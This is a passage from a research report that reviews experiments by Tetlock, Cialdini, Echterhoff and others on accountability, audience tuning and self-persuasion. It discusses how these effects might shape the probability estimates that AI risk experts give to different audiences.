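Participants shifted more toward the liberal partner than toward the conservative one. Most of them were liberal, and Tetlock and colleagues suspect that this climate made people reluctant to move to the right. If so, wanting the approval of one's own group can limit how far one will go to please an outsider. An AI safety researcher might then find it easier to raise her risk estimate for worried colleagues than to lower it for sceptical senators.

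The people who rated the policies first did not reliably shift toward their audience's views. This surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be almost automatic. Instead, it seems to have required time to think about the issues from the other person's point of view. When the researchers controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written, the audience's effect on attitudes shrank but did not vanish. Tetlock's data therefore fit poorly with his view that conformity is a way to avoid thinking.

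Taking a position first also changed how people thought. Among people who had rated the policies minutes earlier, every group that expected a discussion wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group, by 0.17 to 0.32 points. Taking a position did not simplify the thinking of people who expected no discussion, so the need to defend it to someone seems to have mattered.

For an AI researcher, the timing of these effects could matter as much as the audience. Someone who spends a week preparing testimony for a committee whose views she knows has more opportunity to see the question as its members do than someone who is asked without warning. But most experts on AI risk have thought about it for years, and many have already published a figure. The model predicts that those who have published one will repeat it and look for reasons to support it. Their figures would then stay the same across audiences,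 and an observer could easily mistake this consistency for careful, independent judgment.

### Whether the shift outlasts the meeting

A person who shifts her opinion toward an expected listener's may have changed her mind or may only be preparing for an awkward conversation. Cialdini, Levy, Herman and Evenbeck tested this in *Attitudinal Politics* (1973) by cancelling the conversation. Participants who expected to discuss an issue with another student moved toward the middle of the scale. When they learned that the discussion was off, their opinions moved back toward where they had started. Cialdini and his colleagues called such shifts "elastic".

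In *Elastic Shifts of Opinion* (1976), Cialdini and colleagues found that participants who expected to discuss an issue with an opponent became more moderate beforehand if the issue had little personal importance, but more extreme if it mattered to them. The probability of an AI catastrophe matters a great deal to most people who study it, so an alignment researcher about to meet a hostile interviewer might arrive with a higher figure than usual.

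An opinion that returns to its starting point when the meeting disappears was probably never a real change of belief.

The 1989 experiment gives some reason to doubt that all shifts are so superficial. The experimenters promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, yet they still leaned toward the expected partner's views. For each issue, people awaiting a liberal wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones, the anonymous group wrote 1.75 and 0.78, and people awaiting a conservative wrote 1.49 and 0.93. Those who knew their partner's views may have come to see the issues differently, or they may have been rehearsing what to say. Tetlock and colleagues did not cancel the discussion and ask for a second rating, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

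When a meeting is cancelled, participants also don't have to state their opinions out loud, as an expert witness does when giving a figure. Cialdini's results therefore show what can happen to an opinion that someone prepared for an audience but never had to defend. Other experiments examine how people later remember a message they tuned to an audience, and what they believe after advocating a position publicly.

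### Harder thinking and numerical predictions

If people think harder for an audience whose views they don't know, their estimates might improve. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, tested this with predictions they could check. They showed participants real people's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict those people's other answers. Accountable participants predicted more accurately, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. More complex thinking seemed to account for both improvements.

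But two years later, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) showed in *Accountability* that the same kind of thinking can make predictions worse. They tested 160 undergraduates for the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of a relevant one. Participants predicted a student's grade point average. Some were told only how many hours a week he studied, either 31 or 3. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A separate group of students had already judged these details useless for predicting grades.

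Half the participants, the accountable group, expected to discuss their impressions with the researchers in a taped interview. The researchers had told all participants to predict the university average of 3.0 if they had no useful information, so a prediction's distance from 3.0 shows how much the participant relied on the evidence. Without irrelevant details, accountable participants predicted grades 0.62 points from the average, and unaccountable ones 0.58. With irrelevant details, the distance fell to 0.32 for unaccountable participants and 0.11 for accountable ones. When irrelevant details were present, expecting an interview made participants disregard most of what they could have learned from Robert's study hours.

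The same thing happened when participants rated how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. They used an 11-point scale whose midpoint meant "no more or less likely than anyone else". Adding irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury, moved unaccountable participants' ratings from 2.35 points away from the midpoint to 1.45, and accountable participants' ratings from 2.55 to 0.45.

General caution cannot explain this, because accountable participants were no more moderate than the others when they had only relevant evidence. When they had several good reasons for a strong prediction, they made a stronger one than unaccountable participants did. Their mistake was trying to use all the information they were given. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness was superficial.

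A forecaster of AI risk could make the same mistake. Suppose she has one strong argument for a 30% chance of catastrophe. Before meeting a panel of strangers, she adds a dozen considerations about company politics, chip supply and the history of failed predictions, most of them irrelevant to her argument. If she moves her estimate toward a cautious default for each one, she may end up at 15%. An observer might think she had lowered her figure to suit a sceptical panel, even though she didn't know what its members thought.

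### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

The effect of accountability also depends on what a person has to answer for. Under *process accountability*, she must justify how she reached her judgment, while under *outcome accountability* she answers only for whether it was right. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in experiments where people judged others' attitudes. They found that process accountability could improve the calibration of people's probability estimates. Outcome accountability, which they likened to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, gave people a reason to do well but no guidance on how.

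Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, pointed out that such experiments usually last a single session and use questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. They tested the distinction in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants in the main experiment could give and update probabilities for up to 137 events, such as a North Korean long-range missile test before June 2015.

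After the forecasters had trained for 90 minutes, the researchers told one group that it would be judged only on accuracy and a second group that it would be judged only on the quality of its reasoning. Half of the second group's score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. A third group was judged equally on accuracy and reasoning.

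Chang and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, it runs from 0 to 2, so its maximum is twice that of the version described earlier in this report. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts. The last column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question to earn it.

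| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 61% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing (separate, untrained group) | 0.411 | 55% |

The gap between accountable and unaccountable forecasters is the largest but the least trustworthy. The unaccountable forecasters had read about the tournament in the press, used a separate website and had no training. The paper describes random assignment between this group and a comparison group that was accountable for accuracy, but elsewhere it states that assignment to the control condition was not random. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones. But the unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback on their results, so they may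 have done worse because they couldn't learn from their mistakes, whether or not anyone was judging them.

Chang and colleagues assigned people to the other three groups at random, so the advantage of holding forecasters accountable for accuracy rather than reasoning is more credible. The advantage was modest, about 0.23 standard deviations for the averaged forecasts. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones, a difference that a one-session experiment would have missed.

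Forecasters who answered for their reasoning did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6% of these, compared with 8.2% of the explanations from forecasters who answered only for accuracy. But when readers changed a forecast, it improved by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

Listeners can judge an extinction forecast only by the expert's reasoning. Chang's tournament suggests that judging experts this way will encourage them to explain themselves well but do less for their accuracy. If events seem to prove them wrong, experts may also use what Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. A forecaster who overestimated a threat can argue that underestimating it would have been far worse. That argument may justify precautions,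 but it is a poor reason to state a probability higher than one believes.

### When accountability improves judgment

Given such mixed results, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability helps. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful and self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience:

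- whose views they do not know
- that cares about accuracy
- that cares about how they reached their judgment more than about any particular conclusion
- that is reasonably well informed
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Careful thinking improves a judgment only if the error came from too little thought. Participants in the dilution experiment met most of these conditions but did worse because they worked hard on useless information. Chang's results also complicate the preference for judging people on their reasoning, since judging forecasters on their results may work better when they get regular feedback over many months.

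These conditions are demanding and, according to Tetlock, rarely met. In an interview with Beck (2017), he said that accountability almost always influences decisions but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical. Tetlock and Mellers write that accountability can backfire in several ways, such as by making people more reluctant to abandon failing projects or indiscriminately averse to risk and ambiguity. Hall (2015) also cites studies that linked accountability to age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

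A congressional hearing on AI meets few of the conditions. Legislators have a legitimate reason to ask about the risk, but many have made their views public, and some want a particular answer to support a bill. They may also know too little about AI to spot a weak argument. A podcast host may be better informed, but guests can usually learn the host's opinion from an earlier episode. Colleagues are the best informed, but their views are often as easy to guess.

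A panel of outside specialists whose views the expert does not know would come closer, but it would still have to approach her before she had settled on a figure. Most people a panel would want to consult on AI risk settled on one long ago, so having to explain it might make them more defensive rather than more thoughtful.

### Conformity depends on the goal and the group

Knowing an audience's view does not always lead people to adopt it. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) primed participants to focus either on getting along with others or on being accurate, then gave them a business decision and told them that another member of their group favoured a poor solution. Some participants expected to explain their choice to that person. Among them, those primed for accuracy resisted the bad advice, so having to face someone with a known view can encourage people to decide independently if they care enough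 about being right.

This seriously qualifies Tetlock's model, and it ought to apply to experts, whose professions value accuracy. But the priming only made accuracy more salient for one short task with a better and a worse answer. An expert on AI risk may care just as much about accuracy and still have no way to tell that the audience's figure is worse than her own, so moving toward it may feel to her like reasonable humility.

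*Do the Right Thing* describes a rare experiment on professionals: the account, research and creative staff of several advertising agencies. They gave their private judgments of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted, in numbers, how much consumers would like each one. When they expected to justify their predictions, account and research staff, whose supervisors usually favour quantitative analysis, relied more on the data. Accountability made creative staff, who work among people who value empathy and personal judgment, rely on the data less.

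The same demand for justification therefore made two groups in the same agencies diverge. Each group needed to know only which kind of reasoning its colleagues respected, not what number they wanted. Accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Tetlock and Boettger, by contrast, found that it made students less confident.

Something similar could divide AI researchers. Engineers may expect their colleagues to respect measurements of existing systems, while alignment researchers may expect theirs to respect arguments about systems that don't exist yet. If both groups rely on the evidence their colleagues respect, their estimates will diverge even if nobody tries to match a particular figure. Field's survey found a gap between the two fields, but a survey like that can't show whether the gap comes from this kind of pressure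 or from honest disagreement.

### From student attitudes to expert probabilities

Apart from the advertising study and Chang's tournament, most of these experiments used students or other participants who had little at stake. Experts might adjust more or less than these participants did. They know far more about the subject, which should make their opinions harder to move. But an expert may risk her career by disagreeing with a funder or an employer, while a student who disagrees with a stranger risks only brief discomfort.

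The 1989 experiment reproduced both of Tetlock's 1983 findings about known and unknown audiences, but only among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving ratings. Tetlock led both studies. Other researchers have also found that accountability can reduce errors of judgment, but this supports the claim about careful thinking more than the claim about conformity.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none tested whether people shift a stated probability toward the figure their audience is known to favour. The experiments in which people moved toward a known view, by Tetlock and by Cialdini, measured attitudes. Tetlock and Kim, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, and Chang and colleagues studied predictions or probabilities, but none of them compared audiences known to favour a high figure with audiences known to favour a low one. The advertising study came closest because it used numerical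 predictions and audiences that preferred different kinds of evidence, but its numbers were ratings of consumers' taste.

Attitudes may be easier to adjust than probabilities. Someone who calls the death penalty "fairly wise" to one person and "slightly wise" to another has hardly contradicted herself, but 10% and 25% are plainly different claims. However, a person whose honest estimate of AI risk is a wide range can adjust the number she states as freely as someone with a vague attitude can adjust her wording. Tetlock's results make it plausible that she would do so when she knows what her listeners think. They don't show how far she would shift, because a change of 0.69 points on a scale from "unfair" to "fair" has no equivalent in log-odds.

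## Experiments on remembering what one told an audience

The students in Cialdini's cancelled discussion never spoke to the partner they had expected. Speaking may change what people later believe, even if they only meant to suit their listeners. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested for this saying-is-believing effect by having people read about a stranger and then describe him to someone who already likes or dislikes him. When the speakers later try to recall what they read, their memories tend to shift toward the description they gave.

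### Describing Michael to Armin

Higgins and Rholes introduced the standard procedure in 1978, and most later experiments follow it closely. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, used this version at the University of Cologne:

- The experimenter asks a participant to read about a student named Michael and describe him to another student, Armin, who must then pick Michael out from among 30 other people.
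- The experimenter mentions in passing that Armin knows Michael and seems to like him, or doesn't seem to.
- The participant reads six short passages about Michael, each of which fits a flattering word and an unflattering one equally well.
- She writes her description without using Michael's name, then spends ten minutes on an unrelated task.
- The experimenter asks her to write down the original passages as exactly as she can.

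Armin is fictional, and participants are told at random that he likes or dislikes Michael. One passage says that Michael always finishes what he has decided to do, however long or hard it is, and rarely changes his mind even when he probably should. A reader could call him persistent or stubborn. Suppose a participant who was told that Armin likes Michael writes to Armin that Michael is determined and never gives up. Later she recalls that Michael finishes whatever he starts, but leaves out that he should sometimes change his mind. Two coders, who don't know which attitude she was told Armin had, would score both texts as positive distortions of the passage. If she had called Michael pig-headed and then remembered only his refusal to change his mind, both scores would be negative.

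After scoring each passage, the coders rate the whole message and the whole recall from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). Zero means no overall slant, however much the participant has forgotten. In Cologne the two coders agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9 in the first experiment.

In the 1978 experiments, participants described the man more positively to an audience that liked him and more negatively to one that didn't. Their recall was slanted the same way, even when they first tried to recall the passages two weeks later. Higgins and Rholes also led some participants to expect to write a message but never had them write it. These participants knew the audience's attitude just as well, but their recall showed no slant. Apparently, knowing the audience's attitude changed people's memory only if they also wrote a slanted description.

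### Feedback, group and goal

Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll tested whether putting a description into words was enough to change the speaker's memory. In their first experiment, 65 students wrote a message describing Michael to Armin. The messages averaged 1.00 when Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. After a ten-minute task, the experimenter told half the students that Armin had recognised Michael from their description, and the other half that he had failed to.

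In the second experiment, 66 students received no feedback, and Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school, a group to which the students felt little similarity. The third experiment, with 127 students, varied both the feedback and Armin's group. The table shows the average slant of participants' recall.

| Experiment | Armin | Recall if Armin liked Michael | Recall if Armin disliked Michael | Gap |
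|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Student, recognised Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| First | Student, failed to | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Second | Student, no feedback | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| Second | Trainee hairdresser, no feedback | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Third | Student, recognised Michael | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| Third | Student, failed to | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Third | Trainee hairdresser, recognised Michael | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
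| Third | Trainee hairdresser, failed to | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

Armin's attitude made a large and statistically reliable difference only when he was a fellow student who seemed to have understood the message. Without feedback, 64 of the 66 participants assumed that he had. The gaps in those three conditions were 1.23, 1.21 and 1.40 standard deviations, which is very large for the effect of a few sentences to a stranger. In the third experiment, when a fellow student failed to recognise Michael, the gap was 0.08 standard deviations.

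The hairdresser results show most clearly that people can remember someone differently from how they described him to an audience. In the second experiment, students who wrote to a hairdresser who disliked Michael described him unfavourably, with messages averaging −0.65, but recalled him slightly favourably.

Each of these averages comes from only about 16 people, so the true effect behind the first experiment's 1.23 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.0 standard deviations. The evidence that feedback matters is stronger than the evidence that Armin's group matters, because feedback changed the effect of Armin's attitude in both experiments that tested it. Armin's group changed that effect in the second experiment, but in the third the difference between students and hairdressers was not statistically significant.

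Participants in the second and third experiments also rated, from 1 to 7, how much one could trust Armin's judgment of other people. Those who trusted him more showed a larger memory bias. Echterhoff and his colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a third variable. Controlling for trust reduced the standardised effect of Armin's group on memory from 0.26 to 0.17, and the effect of feedback from 0.25 to 0.15. Neither of the reduced effects was statistically significant. The indirect effect through trust was significant for feedback but only marginal for Armin's group (p = 0.09).

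In the third experiment, the slant of participants' messages correlated at 0.44 with the slant of their recall among those with high trust in Armin. Among those with low trust, the correlation was 0.01, or almost none. The researchers measured trust but did not assign it at random, so something else about these participants might have affected both their trust and their memory.

The effect of tuning on memory also depends on the speaker's reason for tuning. Echterhoff, Higgins, Kopietz and Groll varied that reason in *How communication goals determine when audience tuning biases memory* (2008). Participants' memories shifted when they tuned their messages to reach a common view with the audience, but not when they had another goal, such as entertaining the audience with exaggerated descriptions. A more extreme message therefore does not necessarily change its writer's memory more.

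### Shared reality and its rivals

Echterhoff and Higgins explain these results by *shared reality*, the sense that one holds the same view as another person and that the view is valid. Michael is ambiguous, so a participant is unsure what to make of him. Armin knows Michael, so Armin's attitude is a clue. If she trusts Armin and he seems to have understood her, she takes her description as her best account of Michael and draws on it when recalling the passages. If she doesn't trust him, she treats the description as something she wrote for his benefit.

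*Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) sets four conditions for two people to share a reality. They must seem to have the same inner state, such as a belief or a feeling, and that state must be about something in the world. They must also have come to it from a suitable motive, and feel that they have successfully connected. A witness who nods along with a senator to get through a hearing does not share a reality with him, even if an observer would say that they agree.

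Speakers' uncertainty about their own judgement appears to matter. When the same research group replaced the essay with a video of ambiguous behaviour, speakers' memory of the man and their liking for him both moved toward the audience's attitude, but only if the experimenters had first told the speakers they were poor judges of other people.

Rehearsal is the obvious alternative explanation. Writing that Michael is persistent makes a person think about his persistence, which should make that side of him easier to remember. Rehearsal may well explain part of the slant, since the participants who wrote nothing in 1978 showed none. But it can't explain all of it, because the feedback in Cologne came after the writing and still removed the slant. More recent work combines the two explanations. Wagner and colleagues (2024) found that creating a shared reality makes it easier to retrieve the traits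 that fit the audience's attitude, as summarised in Yin and Liu's *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025).

Participants might also confuse the two texts and report their own message as if it were the essay. Echterhoff and colleagues give several reasons to expect this: the message is more recent, it is in the participants' own words, and they wrote it in much the same way as they write their recall. Hearing that Armin had failed might have made participants more careful to keep the two texts apart. This explanation fits the hairdresser experiment less well, because nobody there heard that a description had failed, and memory still followed the message less closely for one audience than for the other.

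Failure also gives participants evidence about Michael. If someone who knows him can't recognise him from a description, the description is probably poor, and it makes sense to rely on it less. Echterhoff and colleagues consider a similar explanation, in which the feedback just rewards or punishes the message. They reply that this wouldn't explain why participants trusted Armin less after failure, when average trust was about 3.5, than after success, when it was about 4.6. The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because a participant who hears that Armin got it wrong may well doubt both him and her own description.

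Mood does not explain the results, because participants' ratings of their mood did not predict their memory bias. Neither does cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that is supposed to make people change their beliefs to fit what they have freely said. A participant who misdescribed Michael and achieved nothing by it should feel more discomfort than one whose message worked, so failure should have strengthened the bias, but it removed the bias instead.

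Shared reality became the favoured explanation because it accounts for the effects of the feedback, the group and the goal. But researchers usually infer shared reality from trust or from the memory bias itself, and if they treat the bias as a sign of shared reality, they can't also use it as evidence that shared reality caused the bias.

### Which listeners leave a mark

A second paper, *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory: The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality*, set the procedure in a company. Students described an employee either to a student temp, their equal, or to a member of the company's board. They tuned their descriptions to both audiences, but only those who had written to the temp later misremembered the employee. Trust in the audience mediated this difference. Prendergast's "yes men" say what a superior wants to hear because he controls their pay. If the students are any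 guide, they may do so without changing their own opinions.

The trust in that experiment was both epistemic, meaning that the speaker thought the listener was likely to be right, and relational, meaning that she felt a bond with him. *Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* describes an experiment on the relational side. Participants who regarded the audience as a desirable partner tuned their messages to it, and their memories shifted in the same direction. This suggests that the wish to get along with a listener can affect memory when the speaker likes him. Participants with an undesirable partner did not tune their messages, so the experiment could not show whether tuning to a disliked listener would also affect memory.

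People can also trust outsiders enough for their memory to shift. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, had German participants write to Turkish listeners. The participants' memory shifted when the listener had relevant expertise, and also when three Turkish listeners shared the same attitude. Across all the paper's experiments, the bias was stronger when the audience was more expert, when its members agreed more, and when participants wrote a tuned message. Writing therefore seems to be one influence among several. However, Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues (2007) had stated more strictly that the bias occurs when people produce a message but not when they merely know the audience's attitude.

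People who post online usually address a crowd rather than a single listener. Liang and colleagues (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, studied how much the effect depends on seeing the crowd as a single unit and on trusting its judgment. According to Yin and Liu, the study found that trust in the group strengthens the effect. A safety researcher who writes for a forum she considers well informed might therefore be more susceptible to it than one who posts to millions of strangers on X.

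The effect on a speaker's memory may not be permanent, and it may still be forming when the speaker stops talking. In *Adjusting shared reality*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report that speakers' memories change as their connection with the audience changes afterwards. When the audience belonged to an out-group and the experimenter told speakers that their message had worked, their memories showed no bias. Impersonal news of success, delivered by the experimenter, was apparently not enough to create a connection with the audience.

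Pinelli and colleagues (2022) studied people who described the same person to more than one audience. Participants then learned that one audience had identified the person from their message and another had not. Their later recall was biased only toward the view of the audience that had succeeded. Our researcher who told sceptical senators 10% and a worried podcast host 25% might therefore remember the evidence as closer to the host's view if she followed his argument and the senators looked baffled. A good conversation with one well-briefed senator could instead shift his memory toward the senators' view.

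### Screens, faces and replications

In most of these experiments the speaker never meets the listener. Yin and Liu compared typing to a listener with talking in person. They analysed data from 70 students at Tianjin Normal University, after excluding 10 who had become suspicious. Each student described one ambiguous person by typing and another face to face. The listener, a confederate posing as another participant, either liked both people or disliked both. Yin and Liu reported that the typed description had worked.

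Both messages and memories followed the listener's attitude. Yin and Liu then measured how far recall departed from zero in either direction:

| Listener's attitude | Typed | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the person | 1.76 | 3.17 |
| Disliked the person | 2.10 | 0.78 |

They conclude that a negative audience biases memory more online and a positive one more in person, and they attribute this to the greater anonymity of typing. The figures could also mean that the medium changed the general tone of people's memories but hardly changed the audience's influence. If nearly everyone's recall leaned toward the listener's view, as the overall averages suggest, the gap between the two audiences was just under 4 points in both media, and people who had spoken face to face remembered everybody more kindly.

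The conditions also differed in more than anonymity. In the face-to-face condition, the listener could smile, frown and gesture in line with his supposed attitude, and participants expected to rate each other and be interviewed about the conversation afterwards. Participants who typed expected no further contact. Any of these differences could have made people more generous in person.

Yin and Liu also measured shared reality with two questionnaires. Neither measure explained the difference between the media or correlated significantly with the size of the memory bias. This counts slightly against the theory, although the analysis tested what explains the effect of the medium, not the saying-is-believing effect itself. Yin and Liu cite Schmalbach and colleagues (2019) for a positive correlation between self-reported shared reality and the bias.

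The basic effect has appeared in many experiments since 1978, including ones by Sedikides and by Todorov, and in several countries. Many of the replications share authors, materials or both. Even Yin and Liu, working in Tianjin, thank Wagner and Echterhoff for help with the materials and the choice of topic. There seems to be no preregistered replication, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. The combined analysis of the German and Turkish experiments covers only that paper's own studies, so it can't show whether other laboratories tried the procedure and left null results unpublished. Published papers do include failures to find the effect, but mostly in conditions where the theory predicted them. The effect is very probably real, but it could be a good deal smaller than 1.2 standard deviations.

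### From Michael to the chance of catastrophe

None of these researchers asked participants for a probability. An expert who remembers the evidence on AI risk as more alarming than it was may well raise her estimate, but one experiment gives a reason to be careful about assuming so. Todorov (2002) explicitly told some participants to tailor their description of a person to the audience. Their memories still shifted, but their impressions of the person did not, presumably because they knew why they had written what they wrote and corrected for it. A private probability estimate is more like an impression than a word-for-word memory, so an expert who knows that she softened a figure for a committee might make the same correction.

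A specialist usually sees the evidence years before she meets her audience, whereas the students in Cologne had no opinion of Michael and heard Armin's attitude before they read anything about him. An opinion formed that early may make her harder to sway. Wagner and Echterhoff's *Audience tuning effects on communicators' memory* (2025) examines the role of a speaker's own initial judgment. The specialist can also reread the papers and her own notes, but the students never saw the essay again.

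However, some of the conditions fit AI risk well. The evidence is ambiguous, nobody can check the answer, and specialists mostly discuss the risk with colleagues whom they consider competent and who understand what they say. The effect also doesn't seem to require a topic as simple as a stranger's character. Manis et al. (1974) had people relay arguments about a disputed issue to a peer who seemed to share their view or to reject it, and Echterhoff and colleagues count this among the evidence that what people tell an audience shapes their later memory.

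An older line of research did ask people to estimate a quantity. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif put groups of people in a dark room and asked them to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but in complete darkness a fixed light appears to move. Each group's judgments converged, different groups settled on different answers, and people kept to their group's answer when they later judged alone. Pollis (1967) ran a similar experiment with sounds and found that people held on to a standard more firmly if they had formed it with a member of their own group than with a stranger. These experiments show that a group can shape private estimates of something that none of its members can verify, although the participants had no expertise and were not tuning a message to a known view.

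If trust works for probabilities as it seems to for descriptions of Michael, tuning a figure to please an audience should change a speaker's own view less than tuning it to a trusted peer group. A researcher who tells a hostile committee a low figure to keep its attention has no reason to take the committee's agreement as evidence. When she tells respected colleagues a high figure, their agreement seems to her to confirm it. Suppose her private credence is 20%. She tells the committee 10%, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds, and her colleagues 30%, a shift of 0.54. If none of the first shift carries over into her own view and a third of the second does, she ends up at about 23%, although she shifted her stated figure further for the committee. If she has the same conversation with her colleagues three times, and each moves her a third of the remaining way to 30%, she reaches about 27%. The one-third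 is illustrative, since no experiment has measured this carry-over for probabilities.

The predicted effect depends on whether she trusts her listeners' judgment, not on their job titles. A committee could influence her if she thought its members understood the subject, and a panel of economists who all agreed might do so even if she thought of them as outsiders. Colleagues she considers fools should have little effect. The same process would lower her estimate if she were among engineers who find the danger implausible.

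Moving her estimate toward those of knowledgeable colleagues is often sensible, and an all-things-considered estimate is meant to take their views into account. But the saying-is-believing effect changes her memory of the evidence, and so her independent impression. She may remember the arguments as stronger than they were because she has been presenting them that way to colleagues. If she then also raises her estimate because those colleagues are worried, she has counted their opinion twice, perhaps without noticing. Wagner and Echterhoff argued in a conference talk that social influence on memory can arise in ordinary conversation without anyone intending it or being aware of it.

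An experiment could test this fairly directly. Researchers would record specialists' private probability estimates, then randomly assign them to write a short assessment for either respected peers or legislators. Both audiences would be known to favour the same figure. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask the specialists for their estimates again and have them summarise the evidence from memory. If those who had tuned their assessments to the legislators drifted as far as those who had tuned theirs to peers, the drift would not depend on trust, at least for probabilities.

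## Experiments on advocacy, public commitment and later belief

Experts on AI risk often argue for a conclusion, sometimes against an opponent, and their probability estimates stay on record. Arguing might move their own beliefs toward the side they defend, an effect known as *self-persuasion*. Stating an estimate might also make them slower to change it when new evidence arrives.

Self-persuasion and slow revision would each leave an expert's private credence close to what she said in public, so an observer could hardly tell them apart, but experimenters can. To test for self-persuasion, they assign people a position to argue. To test for slow revision, they let people state their own view and then show them information that ought to change it.

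### Debaters who did not choose their side

Campaigners usually already believe what they argue, so their beliefs cannot show whether arguing changed their minds. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment to run experiments at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had, on average, more than two years of debating experience. They debated 19 motions, on subjects such as breaking up technology companies and funding geoengineering.

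Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered a short survey just before speaking. They estimated the probability of a factual statement that, if true, would help one side's case. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, the statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favour was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. This excluded their own debate, so confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer.

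The researchers rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. The larger the squared error of a debater's estimate, as measured by the Brier score, the lower her chance of winning the prize. If she said 70%, she had a 91% chance of winning when the statement was true and a 51% chance when it was false. A debater who believed 60% therefore had the best chance of winning if she said 60%.

At the start of each tournament, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated the facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also thought their side's case about 6 points more likely to win in the other rooms. Adjudicators, who had no side to argue, gave average answers between those of the two sides, which suggests that both sides' beliefs had shifted.

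The debate did little to narrow the gap in factual beliefs between opposing debaters. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap was about 5 points, down from 7, and the drop could easily be chance. Debaters had been listening, since in the online tournaments they could now list 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8. Yet their confidence in their own side's case did not fall. When the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the remaining gap was still there. Cialdini's elastic shifts, by contrast, disappeared as soon as he cancelled the discussion.

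A gap of 7 points near 50% is about 0.29 in log-odds. If two researchers who both believed the probability was 10% had to argue opposite sides, and the same log-odds gap opened up between them, they would end up at about 9% and 11%. That difference is far too small to explain why one person would say 10% and another 25%. An expert who argues the same side for years might move much further, but a tournament cannot test this because debaters get a new topic in every round.

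The effect was also about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people persuade themselves easily. The effect did vary by topic in the tournaments. The shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, and there was no shift on some other motions.

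### Whether money and experience protect people

In the online tournaments, the prize for an accurate answer was either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about the same for both prizes. The gap in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, but not reliably.

The payments gave debaters less reason to be accurate than the prizes suggest, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that the beliefs were sincere and hard to dislodge. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, small errors cost almost nothing. A debater whose answer was 3.5 points from her honest belief, half the average gap, lowered her chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about 6 cents with €50 at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost of self-persuasion at about €2 with the larger prize, but they compared debaters with adjudicators, who may have known more. Some debaters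 may therefore have answered as advocates, without believing what they wrote. The gap that remained the next day counts against this explanation, since by then the debaters had argued about something else.

Experience reduced the gap between the sides on factual questions, which was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 among the others. But experienced debaters were just as prone as novices to overrate their side's case. Awareness of the problem doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it either, since adjudicators from the same community predicted that the sides would diverge and even overestimated how far apart they would be on the facts.

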